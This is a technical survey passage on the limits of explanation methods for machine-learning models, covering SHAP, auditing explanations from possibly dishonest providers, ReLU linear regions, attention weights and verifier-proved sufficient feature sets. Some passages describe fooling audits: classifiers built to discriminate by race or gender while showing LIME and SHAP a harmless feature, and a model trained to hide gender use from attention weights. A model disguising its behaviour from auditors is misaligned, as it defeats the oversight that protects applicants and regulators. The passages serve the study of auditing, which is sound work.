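The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that the feature is continuous and some reference data lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, where one training example is enough. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either kind of behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods identify a linear model correctly.

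Completeness causes this problem, as an example with one feature shows. An applicant's credit score is 60, which is also the average, so a complete method must give her income an attribution of 0. One such model adds 2 points per thousand dollars around her income. Another subtracts 2 points per thousand dollars there, and its outputs for richer and poorer applicants still bring the average to 60. A small raise would help her under the first model and hurt her under the second, though the attribution is 0 in both cases. In general, one can fix any behaviour near the input and then adjust the model elsewhere until the attribution takes any chosen value.

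A reader who mistakes a Shapley value for a gradient takes a true comparison with the average for a statement about how changing an input, such as a person's income, would change the model's output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Liu and others inferred from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit, an inference that is not valid in general.

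The theorem concerns the worst possible models, and trained networks may be better behaved, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They used explanations to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The experiments support the theorem, but the networks were small by current standards, so the results don't show how often explanations of larger models would mislead a user.

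The gradient did better because the questions were local. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that it can distinguish sensitive features from insensitive ones if the changes are small enough. This is compatible with the result by Günther and colleagues, because how small the changes must be depends on the model. A function may be flat at the input and steep very close to it, and its gradient at the input doesn't show where the flat part ends.

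Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, which is to run the model on many nearby inputs. They assume a Lipschitz constant $L$ and look for a change in output of at least $\varepsilon$ as one feature moves by up to $\delta$. With $n$ randomly chosen runs, their test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

The Lipschitz bound prevents the output from jumping up and back between two neighbouring values. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each run has a 40% chance of detecting the change, and five runs together have a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features and similar settings, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires about 20,000 runs.

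The impossibility theorem for SHAP still holds for models that satisfy the same Lipschitz bound. Whether information about the neighbourhood is enough therefore depends on the claim. A limit on how fast the output can change supports a claim based on running the model on nearby inputs, but it doesn't let us predict the effect of a raise from SHAP's comparison with the average applicant.

### When the provider may be dishonest

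A developer could supply the missing information by disclosing a bound on curvature or attesting that an explanation is locally stable. But a company that wants its hiring model to look fair has a reason to exaggerate. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether outsiders could detect the exaggeration.

In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's setting, the auditor might be a regulator or a group of applicants who pool their decision letters. The auditor sees a random sample of cases, each with the model's decision and an explanation, but cannot run the model. An explanation consists of a region $R_x$ around the input and a simple classifier $g_x$ that is supposed to match the model there. Anchors fit this form directly, with a constant classifier. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that gradients and LIME fit it implicitly, with a linear classifier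 in a small region, while SHAP does not.

The local loss of an explanation is the share of cases in $R_x$ on which $g_x$ and the model disagree. To estimate how many explanations have a local loss of at least some threshold $\gamma$, the auditor needs to see other cases inside their regions. The difficulty therefore depends on the locality $\lambda$, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains.

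Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. For any auditor, there are a model and a set of explanations for which a smaller sample leaves at least a one-in-three chance of an inaccurate estimate. They also describe an auditor who succeeds with a number of cases of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2}$$

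leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the relative error allowed in the threshold and $\varepsilon_2$ the error allowed in the estimated share. If every region contains at least 1% of the population, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon_1$ are 0.1 and $\varepsilon_2$ is 0.01, the formula gives about a million cases.

With many features, the regions may have to be far smaller. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For an input on the outer sphere, any linear explanation that applies within a ball either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the cases in the ball or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion, so an auditor would hardly ever see a second case in the same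 region. The example is artificial, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect explanations of images to be at least as local, because a map of important pixels in one photograph is unlikely to apply to any other natural photograph.

A provider can make the local loss zero by shrinking the region to the input itself, but the explanation is then tautological. A successful audit doesn't show that a particular explanation is good either, because it estimates how many explanations are bad across the population. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard passing the audit as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

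An auditor who can choose inputs and run the model on them can test cases inside the region without waiting for them to turn up. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies such an auditor, who also knows what class of model the provider uses and wants to find out whether the model uses a particular feature, such as gender. If the model is linear and the provider honestly returns the nearest counterfactual, one query is enough. The shortest path to the other prediction runs parallel to the model's weight vector, so gender changes along that path exactly when its weight isn't zero.

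If the provider returns true decisions but may lie in the explanations, the auditor has to check the explanations. She can estimate an anchor's precision by sampling inputs that satisfy its rule. By the inequality that Yadav and colleagues use, about 740 samples bring the estimate within 0.05 of the true value with 95% confidence. But if she only wants to know whether changing gender alters at least 5% of decisions, she could compare 59 random pairs of inputs that differ only in gender. If gender matters that much, she would find a difference with 95% probability. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise her to ignore the anchors when she has good reason to expect lies. A single query shows whether a counterfactual gets the other prediction, but verifying that it is the nearest such input can be computationally hard.

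Knowing the class of model can also expose a false account. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a model that approves applicants of one gender when their income is above \$50,000 and applicants of the other gender when it isn't. With honest counterfactuals, the provider would advise some applicants to earn more and others to earn less. If the provider claimed that the model was linear, an auditor who saw both kinds of advice would know the claim was false, because raising income can move a linear score in only one direction. But this test relies on a contradiction between the provider's claim and its counterfactuals. If the auditor has no independent knowledge of the class, the provider can avoid the contradiction by not claiming that the model is linear.

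Running an explanation method oneself isn't a complete defence, because the provider also controls the model. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decide by race or gender alone on realistic inputs but use a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create. They tested them on data about criminal defendants, local crime rates and loan applicants. With one harmless feature as the disguise, LIME ranked that feature first for every test case in two datasets and for 91% in the third. SHAP was harder to mislead. The disguise removed the sensitive feature from first place in 84% to 100% of cases, but it also changed some of the decisions it was meant to hide, so the disguised classifiers agreed with the original biased ones on only 75% to 91% of cases.

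In these cases, LIME could correctly describe the classifier's behaviour on the altered inputs and still mislead a regulator, who wants to know how the classifier treats real people. Ribeiro and colleagues' misfit estimate for LIME might not reveal the problem, because it would use the same altered inputs. A condition based on the model's behaviour around an input must therefore cover the inputs that matter to the user, not only those that are easy to generate.

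How far someone can rely on information about the neighbourhood depends on who supplies it. A developer debugging her own model can compute a bound from its weights and has no reason to falsify it. A rejected applicant must rely on what the bank tells her, unless someone she trusts has examined the model. Even then, she needs to know that the bank used that model for her application. Yadav and colleagues note that an auditor cannot tell if a provider answers every query from a different model. They suggest that the provider give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the auditor's queries instead.

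## Linear regions and attention weights: conditions read off the model's equations

For some networks, a developer can use the model's weights to check for herself whether an explanation is locally stable, by computing how far from an input the gradient there stays valid. The simplest case is a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs).

### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

A ReLU unit computes its pre-activation, $z$, by adding a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs. If $z$ is positive, the unit is active and outputs $z$. Otherwise it outputs 0.

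Suppose the input changes, but every active unit stays active and every inactive unit stays inactive. Each layer then multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed constants. Several such steps in a row amount to one multiplication and one addition, so the whole network behaves as an affine function, which is a linear function plus a constant. For every input $x'$ with the same pattern of active units as $x$,

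$$f(x') = f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot(x'-x)$$

This equation has no error term. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) prove that the inputs sharing a pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides that contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a classifier, $f$ is the score of a class before softmax, the nonlinear last step that turns scores into probabilities.

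The gradient therefore predicts every change that stays inside the region. To use this, the developer needs to know where the region ends.

### The distance to the edge

The edge lies where some unit's pre-activation reaches 0. Inside the region, each pre-activation is also an affine function of the input, so its distance from 0 is its present size divided by the length of its gradient. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, take the smallest of these distances over all units $j$:

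$$r(x) = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\lVert \nabla z_j(x) \rVert}$$

The affine formula for a unit deep in the network stops holding once an earlier unit switches, but this doesn't affect the minimum, because all the formulas hold until the first switch.

The function $f(x) = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ has one unit. At the input (1, 1), the unit's pre-activation is 1 and its gradient is (1, 1). The gradient has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the edge of the linear region is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ away. Any change shorter than this alters the output by exactly the amount the gradient predicts. Setting both features to 0 is a change of length 1.41. The gradient predicts an output of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, but the actual output is 0 because the unit has switched off.

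The radius gives only a sufficient condition. Raising both features to 2 is also a change of length 1.41, and the gradient correctly predicts the output of 3 there. The region here is the half-plane where $x_1 + x_2$ is at least 1, and the radius covers only the largest circle around (1, 1) that fits inside it.

A developer interested in one particular change can avoid this loss by running the network on the altered input and comparing its pattern of active units with the original's. If the patterns match, the gradient is exact at every point on the line between the two inputs, because inputs that share a pattern form a convex set. Lee and colleagues extend this to many directions at once. With $D$ features, they move each feature up and down by the same amount, one at a time. If all $2D$ altered inputs keep the pattern, so does every input whose changes add up to no more than that amount,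 however they are divided among the features. For a bank's model with 22 features, this check would take 44 runs.

In the terms of Günther and colleagues, the gradient inside the radius is a locally stable explanation that doesn't change at all.

### How far the guarantee reaches in trained networks

Chu and colleagues trained small networks with ten hidden ReLUs to tell coats from pullovers in 784-pixel pictures. Ten ReLUs allow 1,024 on/off patterns, but the 8,000 training images produced only 23. In a second version, which allowed no negative weights and favoured weights of zero, a single region held more than 98% of the training images. For any two images in that region, the same pixel weights account exactly for the difference between their scores.

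Coverage can be this high because the second network is close to a linear model. It classified 86.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 83.9% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

The larger network that Lee and colleagues measured had four hidden layers of 300 units each and recognised handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. Each of its 10,000 test images fell into a different region. The median radius was about 0.0006 on a scale where a black pixel is 0 and a white pixel is 1, which is smaller than the difference of 0.0039 between neighbouring shades of grey when there are 256 shades.

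The radius describes the least favourable direction, which may involve many pixels at once. Under the $2D$ test, the median total change allowed was 0.0053, divided among the pixels in any way. For a typical image, the guarantee covers a one-shade change in any single pixel but not a two-shade change. Masking a white pixel by making it black is a change of 1, which exceeds the total allowed for every test image, the largest being below 0.09.

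Almost every input has some positive radius, since few lie exactly on the edge of a linear region. The condition's coverage is therefore close to 100% if any radius will do, but it is zero on these test images if the user needs a radius of 0.01. A coverage figure is meaningless without the size of the change allowed.

Lee and colleagues enlarged the regions by adding a training penalty that pushes pre-activations away from 0 and keeps their gradients small. The median radius rose to 0.0092 at the same accuracy, and to about 0.03 in a network that was one percentage point less accurate. In the less accurate network, the image with the highest limit could change by a total of 2.2, enough to cover masking any single pixel, but the limit was 0.32 or less for three quarters of the images.

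Large inputs require a lot of computation, because finding the gradients of all the units takes one run more than the number of input values, although the runs can happen in parallel. That is 785 runs for a digit and about 268,000 for the colour photographs in another of Lee and colleagues' experiments, which used a network of 18 layers. There, instead of computing radii, they searched for small alterations that changed the gradient as much as possible, with each colour value free to move by 8/256. The median of the largest changes they found was only about 6% lower with their training method. A stable prediction is no evidence that its explanation is stable, since the ordinary network gave a new label to only 42 of the 1,024 altered images, even though the search had picked them for their distorted gradients.

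Most users want to know how a model responds to changes that cross many region boundaries, such as deleting a word or covering part of a picture. Chu and colleagues tested such changes by setting the pixels with the largest weights to zero, and the predictions changed more than when LIME chose the pixels. This suggests that the weights are useful for choosing which pixels to mask, but their proof covers only masked images that stay in the original region, and proving a claim across many regions requires a neural-network verifier.

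### Smooth models and the gradient

Many networks use smooth functions in place of ReLUs. Their gradients change continuously, so they generally have no regions where the gradient is exact. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, ask which scores are faithful for a differentiable classifier with continuous features. They call a vector of scores $s$ locally quantitatively faithful if

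$$f(x+h) = f(x) + s\cdot h + e(h), \qquad \frac{e(h)}{\lVert h\rVert} \to 0 \ \text{ as } h \to 0$$

Here $h$ is the change in the input and $e(h)$ is the error in the predicted output. The error must shrink faster than the change. If it only had to shrink, any scores would meet the condition, because a very small change in the input barely changes the output of a continuous model.

Potyka and colleagues prove that only the gradient satisfies this definition. If two different vectors of scores both satisfied it, then for changes in some direction their predictions would differ by an amount proportional to the size of the change, so their errors could not both shrink faster than the change.

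The theorem determines which scores to report if the claim is about small changes. It doesn't show that users should ask about small changes. The result isn't surprising, because the definition is close to the textbook definition of a derivative. A Shapley value fails the test because it measures something other than the effect of small changes. Potyka and colleagues recommend the gradient for continuous data and differentiable models, and argue that its poor reputation comes from text and images, where features change in discrete steps.

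They also study a weaker requirement, that a positive score means the output rises with the feature and a negative score means it falls. The gradient satisfies this near every input. If the model is also monotonic, meaning that raising a feature never reverses the direction of its effect, a gradient that isn't zero gives the right direction at any distance. For example, if a bank builds its model so that more income never lowers the credit score, it could tell an applicant whose gradient for income is positive that any higher income would raise her credit score.

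Without monotonicity, the guarantee may hold only very close to the input. Potyka and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects unusual values, with output $\sigma(x^2)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $x$ is the deviation from normal. At $x = -0.5$ the output is 0.56. Raising $x$ to 0 lowers the output to 0.50, as the negative gradient indicates, but raising it to 1 increases the output to 0.73. The closer the input is to 0, the smaller the neighbourhood in which the gradient gives the right direction.

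### From a limit on curvature to a radius

The definition promises that some neighbourhood exists but doesn't give its size. A limit on curvature does. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. The actual change in output is the sum of the gradient's contributions along the line from $x$ to $x+h$, so the error in the gradient's prediction is

$$e(h) = \int_0^1 \bigl[\nabla f(x+th) - \nabla f(x)\bigr]\cdot h \; dt$$

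At a fraction $t$ of the way along, the gradient has changed by at most $\beta t\lVert h\rVert$, so the integrand is at most $\beta t\lVert h\rVert^2$ in size. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert h\rVert^2$, the bound on the error for the applicant's raise.

The bound also provides a test on a single input. It guarantees that the error stays within a tolerance $\tau$ if the change is no longer than $\sqrt{2\tau/\beta}$. It also guarantees the direction of feature $i$'s effect if that feature changes by less than $2\,|\partial_i f(x)|/\beta$, because the error then cannot exceed the predicted change.

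For the classifier that detects unusual values, the curvature never exceeds 0.5. At $x = -0.5$ the gradient is −0.246, so the test guarantees the direction for any change below 0.98. The true limit is 1, because the output returns to 0.56 at $x = 0.5$. At $x = -0.05$, the guaranteed distance is just under 0.1, and the true limit is again slightly larger. The same curvature bound thus gives a different, nearly optimal radius at each input.

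The result is so good because the function is simple enough for us to find its exact maximum curvature. For a deep network, the easiest method is to bound each layer and combine the bounds with the chain rule. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance and has a curvature of at most 1, the combined bound is 523,776. To keep the prediction's error below 0.01, the input could then move by only 0.0002. The network's actual curvature around the input may be far smaller, but the developer cannot use that until she has proved it.

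### An exact copy at one input

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computes sets of matrices that reproduce the output of language models almost exactly, even though the models contain several kinds of non-linear step. The models have up to 70 billion parameters and include versions of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

Golden's method relies on each non-linear step multiplying a linear term by a factor that depends on the input. For example, the Swish function is $x$ times $\sigma(x)$, and an attention layer multiplies linear functions of the tokens by weights that depend on the whole text. Golden runs the model on a text, records these factors and treats them as constants. The remaining operations are linear, so they combine into one matrix for each token. Multiplying each token's vector by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's output vector,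 with a relative error of about one in a million at ordinary numerical precision.

The ReLU equation relied on the same idea. A ReLU multiplies its pre-activation by 1 or 0, and that factor stays constant until the input reaches the edge of its linear region. The factors in a language model, however, change with almost any change to the input. Golden writes that the matrices must be recomputed for every text and would be extremely different even for an input a short distance away.

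The function $x \cdot x$, which has one feature, shows the problem with freezing. Freezing the first factor at its value for the input 3 gives $3x$, which correctly equals 9 at that input. At 4 it gives 12, while the true output is 16. The ordinary gradient at 3 is 6, so it predicts 9 + 6 = 15 at 4, which is much closer.

The same happens in general. Golden finds that multiplying the input by his matrices reproduces the model's output, while multiplying it by the model's ordinary gradient doesn't. Yet by the theorem of Potyka and colleagues, only the ordinary gradient predicts the effects of small input changes with an error that shrinks faster than the change. Golden's matrices therefore pass the reconstruction test but predict these effects less accurately than the gradient, which fails it.

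Exact reconstruction at one point is also too easy to achieve. For any input vector $x$ other than zero and any output vector $y$, the matrix

$$J = \frac{y\,x^{\top}}{x^{\top}x}$$

satisfies $Jx = y$. Anyone can write it down from the input and output alone, without looking at the model. A small reconstruction error therefore cannot show that a matrix describes the model's computation.

Golden's matrices have a better claim than this one because he derives them from the model's components. They correctly state how the token vectors combine into the output when the factors keep their present values. They also seem to contain meaningful information. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", their main directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "Marin". In a pilot test, Golden mixed the output of a matrix computed for "The Golden Gate" into a model's processing of "Here is a painting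 of the", and the model continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. This is evidence that the matrix carries information about a topic, but it doesn't test whether the matrix predicts the effect of changing a word.

Golden suggests that behaviour close to the input matters less for language models, because real texts contain only whole tokens, so most nearby points never occur as inputs. This removes one use for a local guarantee without providing another. Replacing "Marin" with "Oakland" swaps one token's vector for another's, and the frozen factors may change too.

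### Different attention weights, same output

Golden freezes the attention weights, among other factors, and many people read these weights as explanations in their own right. For each position in the text, an attention head gives each token a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and returns the weighted average of vectors called values, one per token. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) ask whether a head's output determines its weights, and call the weights identifiable if it does.

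Suppose an attention head reads three tokens whose values are the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Equal weights give an output of 1, as do the weights 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 and the weights 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, so the output can stay the same whether the middle token has nearly all the weight or hardly any.

In general, let $a$ be the row of weights for $n$ tokens and $V$ the matrix whose rows are their values, each with $d$ numbers. Adding $\tilde a$ to the weights gives another valid set with the same output if

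$$\tilde a V = 0, \qquad \tilde a\,\mathbf{1} = 0, \qquad a + \tilde a \ge 0$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The first condition consists of $d$ equations that keep the output the same, and the second is one equation that keeps the total at 1. With $n$ unknowns, this leaves at least $n - d - 1$ independent directions. The head computes its weights with a softmax, which makes them all positive, so a short enough step in any of these directions also satisfies the third condition.

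The language model BERT-base has heads of dimension 64. A text of 66 tokens is therefore enough for different attention weights to give the same output (65 would be enough if the weights didn't have to add up to 1). With 512 tokens, there are at least 447 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. Brunner and colleagues note that when a head puts almost all its weight on one token, the weights may be able to change only very slightly.

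To remove the ambiguity, they propose subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and they call the rest effective attention. In texts of up to 128 tokens, effective and raw attention were identical below 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as the texts grew longer. Earlier work had found that BERT's middle layers attend heavily to the markers that separate passages of text. This heavy attention disappeared in the effective weights, which agrees with evidence from gradients that attention to these markers has little effect.

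### Which alternatives could the head have produced?

These results count every set of weights that would give the same output, including some that the head cannot produce. A head computes a key vector for each token and a query vector for the current position, and a token's weight depends on how well its key matches the query. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts an alternative set of weights only if this key-query computation could produce it.

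The three-token example shows how much this can matter. Let the keys be single numbers, so that a query $q$ gives a token with key $k$ a weight proportional to $e^{qk}$. If the keys are 0, 1 and 2, a larger query moves weight towards the tokens with larger values, so the output rises steadily. Only $q = 0$ gives an output of 1, so equal weights are the only weights that a query can produce with that output. If the keys are 0, 1 and 0, the weights are in the ratio $1 : e^q : 1$, and every query gives an output of 1, even though the middle token's weight can be anything between 0 and 1.

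The objection is right, and it weakens the rule about length. Alternative weights exist mathematically for a text with more than 65 tokens, but whether the head could have produced them depends on the keys and values for that text, so identifiability in this stricter sense has to be tested for each input.

### Unique weights can still mislead

*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) accepts the problem that Brunner and colleagues identified but rejects their solution, effective weights, because these may be negative and needn't add up to 1. It proposes "efficient" attention weights, which are unique and also form a probability distribution.

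An explanation can be unique in this sense without being faithful. Suppose two heads both read the values 0, 1 and 2, one with weights of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 and the other with weights of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Both return 1, so any method that picks one set of weights for each output must give them the same explanation. Effective attention gives 0, 0.2 and 0.4 for both. If the middle value rises from 1 to 2 and the heads keep their weights, the first head returns 1.98 and the second 1.02. The raw weights predict both outputs correctly, but the effective weights predict 1.2 for each head.

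A developer can read the raw weights directly from the model instead of inferring them from the output. They are an accurate description of how the head averaged its values, even if other weights would have given the same result. If other weights would have done so, the actual weights weren't necessary to produce this output, so Brunner and colleagues are right to warn against reading a large weight as a large influence.

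For short texts, the weights may be unique, but they describe only one step of the computation. If the next layer multiplied the head's output by zero, the weights would still be unique, yet no token would affect the prediction through that head. In later layers, each position also carries information from other words, so a large weight on the fifth position is partly a weight on words other than the fifth. Brunner and colleagues find that the original token contributes less to its position with each layer, though it usually remains the largest single contributor.

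A user therefore cannot determine whether a word mattered by checking the length of a text, or even the exact number of free directions. Pruthi and others trained a model to use gender without showing it in the attention weights, and those weights could still have been unique on every short text.

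## Proving that a set of features is sufficient

A developer can sometimes prove that certain features were enough for a prediction, over a much larger region of inputs than the single linear region where a ReLU network's gradient is exact. The bank made such a claim about its applicant's income and payment record, and proved it with one inequality. For a neural network, the proof needs a neural-network verifier, which is software that proves or refutes a property of a network over a whole continuous region of inputs.

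Let $\Omega$ be the domain, meaning the set of altered inputs that the claim covers. A set $S$ of features is sufficient for the prediction at $x$ if

$$\text{for every } x' \in \Omega: \quad x'_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class, and $x'_S = x_S$ means that $x'$ and $x$ agree on every feature in $S$. The claim covers only inputs in the domain. For a photograph, the domain might contain every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 5% of the full brightness range.

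For inputs of a fixed size, the set of all features is always sufficient, because it leaves nothing to change. For graphs and strings, *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) shows that whether a sufficient explanation exists depends on the classifier and on which parts of the input an explanation may select. A sufficient set is informative only if it leaves out at least one feature. It is minimal if removing any one of its features would make it insufficient. Researchers also call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation, a prime implicant or a sufficient reason.

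Sufficiency over a domain is stricter than the common test of keeping only the highlighted features. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* discusses a classifier that accepts a graph if every node has an edge. Suppose the input is a triangle and the explanation highlights one edge with its two nodes. The explanation passes the test because the classifier also accepts that edge and its nodes alone. But if we put the third node back without its edges, the classifier rejects the graph, so the explanation isn't sufficient.

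### Freeing one feature at a time

The simplest way to find a minimal set is a deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed at its current value. It then frees one feature, letting it take any value in the domain, and uses the verifier to check whether the prediction can change. If the prediction can't change, the feature stays free. If it can, the algorithm permanently fixes the feature again. The algorithm repeats this for each remaining feature, and the features still fixed at the end are the explanation.

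The algorithm needs only one pass over the features. It keeps a feature only when some change to that feature and the features already freed alters the prediction. That change is still possible after the algorithm frees more features, so a second test would also keep the feature. The verifier also returns the input that altered the prediction, so the user gets a counterfactual for each feature in the explanation.

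The explanation can depend on the order in which the algorithm tries to free features. Suppose a model with three yes-or-no features returns "positive" if $2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \ge 2$, and the input is (1, 1, 1). If the algorithm starts with $x_2$, it can free both $x_2$ and $x_3$, because $x_1$ alone keeps the sum at 2 or more. Freeing $x_1$ too would allow a sum of 0, so the explanation is $\{x_1\}$. If the algorithm starts with $x_1$, it can free that feature, because $x_2$ and $x_3$ together keep the sum at 2 or more. Freeing either of them too would allow a sum of 1, so the explanation is $\{x_2, x_3\}$.

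Both sets are provably sufficient and minimal, but they share no features. Proving that a set is sufficient therefore doesn't show that the other features played no part, or that the prediction needed the features in that set. In this example, changing any single feature doesn't change the prediction.

In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) apply the deletion algorithm to image classifiers. They suggest that the algorithm could expose bias in a model for diagnosing skin disease, because skin tone would appear in the explanation. But the algorithm may leave skin tone out if it tests features in a different order. If $x_1$ were an applicant's gender, a bank could choose the order that gives $\{x_2, x_3\}$, which omits gender.

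La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, offer a better test. They call a decision biased if changing only the protected features can alter it, and they prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient set contains a protected feature. The verifier can check for bias with one query that fixes everything except the protected features. By this definition, the same model's decision is biased at (1, 1, 0), where changing gender alone would alter the decision by lowering the sum from 3 to 1, but unbiased at (1, 1, 1), where changing gender alone cannot alter it.

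### How a verifier covers infinitely many inputs

A classifier's margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. The prediction stays the same as long as the margin is positive, so the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region.

Suppose a feature $x$ can vary between −0.8 and 0.8, and the margin is

$$1 - \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$$

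Each of the two ReLUs outputs a value between 0 and 0.8. If the verifier bounds them separately, its lower bound on the margin is 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6. This negative bound doesn't show whether the prediction can change, because the two units can never both output 0.8. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If $x$ is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the margin is $1 - x$, which is at least 0.2. If $x$ is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the margin is $1 + x$, which is also at least 0.2. The margin is positive in both cases, so no value of $x$ in the region changes the prediction.

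With $n$ units that could each be active or inactive, there are up to $2^n$ cases, or about a million for 20 units. Verifiers split into cases only where the bounds are inconclusive. They also search for counterexamples and usually have a time limit. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it always reaches an answer. The deletion algorithm needs only soundness to return a sufficient set. If the verifier stops without an answer, the algorithm keeps the feature, so the set may be larger than necessary but is still sufficient.

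### Results for image classifiers

Wu and colleagues' classifier for handwritten digits had two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs each and was 92% accurate. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) extended the approach to networks with up to 230,000 ReLUs. The table gives averages per image and shows the permitted change to each pixel as a share of the full range. Each digit image has 784 pixels.

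| Source | Images | ReLUs | Permitted change | Pixels in explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | digits | 20 | 5% | 181 | 3 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | digits | 20 | 10% | 71 | 21 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | digits | 100 | 20% | 83 | 48 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | photographs | 24,600 | 3% | 462 | 19 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | digits | 230,000 | 25% | 457 | 74 minutes |
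| De Palma and colleagues | photographs | 230,000 | 6% | 733 | 109 minutes |

The rows differ in more than size, because De Palma and colleagues' two larger networks were trained to be provably robust. Each result for 230,000 ReLUs is an average over only three images.

These regions are far larger than those in which a gradient is exact, which had a median radius of about 0.0006 in Lee and colleagues' digit network. In De Palma and colleagues' largest digit network, about 327 pixels can each change by up to 0.25 at once without changing the predicted class. But this guarantee is weaker because it covers only the predicted class, while the gradient predicts the scores.

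The explanations often include pixels that people would ignore. For a "2", Wu and colleagues found that the explanation included some of the black background, because white pixels there could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3". The size of an explanation also depends on the order in which the algorithm frees the pixels. Wu and colleagues start with the pixels that affect the model's confidence least. When they used a random order instead, the average explanation grew from 181 pixels to 294.

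De Palma and colleagues achieve some of their gains in speed without making explanations larger. Their algorithm frees groups of features together, reuses the cases from earlier proofs, and starts its search for a counterexample from the point that came closest to being one in the previous query. For the digit network with 20 ReLUs, these techniques reduced the time from 183 seconds to 21 without changing the average size of the explanation.

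For larger networks, they also relaxed the requirement that the explanation be minimal. The ordinary algorithm took about four hours per digit on the network with 230,000 ReLUs. The verifier found no counterexamples, so it didn't prove that any of the 452 pixels in the average explanation was needed. The relaxed algorithm puts undecided pixels in a separate group and lets them vary in later queries. This enlarges the region the verifier searches, so counterexamples are easier to find, and each query stops when the verifier finds one.

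The relaxed explanations averaged 457 pixels, with counterexamples for 207 of them and no answer for the rest. The explanations are still provably sufficient. But a counterexample may now also rely on changes to the undecided pixels, so it doesn't prove that the explanation needs the pixel being tested.

Every input has some sufficient set, so this condition formally covers all inputs, but its usefulness depends on how often the set is small. A user learns little about what the network relied on from a proof that 457 of 784 pixels are enough. The set can also be too small to help. For one image of a "0", Wu and colleagues found that every pixel could vary by 1% at once without changing the prediction. The explanation was therefore empty, which proves that the prediction is stable but doesn't identify any important pixels.

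### Text models

La Malfa and colleagues explained classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative. These networks had at most six layers and 20,000 parameters, and they took texts of up to 100 words, with each word given as a vector of numbers. For each word outside the explanation, the domain contained the smallest box around the vectors of its nearest neighbours, often 15 or 25 of them.

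They looked for the smallest sufficient set, which the deletion algorithm may miss. One of their methods uses counterexamples. Each counterexample changes certain features, and any sufficient set must fix at least one of them. In the three-feature example, changing $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0 overturns the prediction, so a sufficient set must contain $x_1$ or $x_2$. Changing $x_1$ and $x_3$ also overturns it, so the set must also contain $x_1$ or $x_3$. The smallest set that meets both requirements is $\{x_1\}$, and the verifier confirms that it is sufficient. If it weren't, the verifier would return another counterexample and the search would continue.

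The explanations helped diagnose some errors. One network classified "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative, and the explanation suggested that the network had relied on "not" without recognising the double negative.

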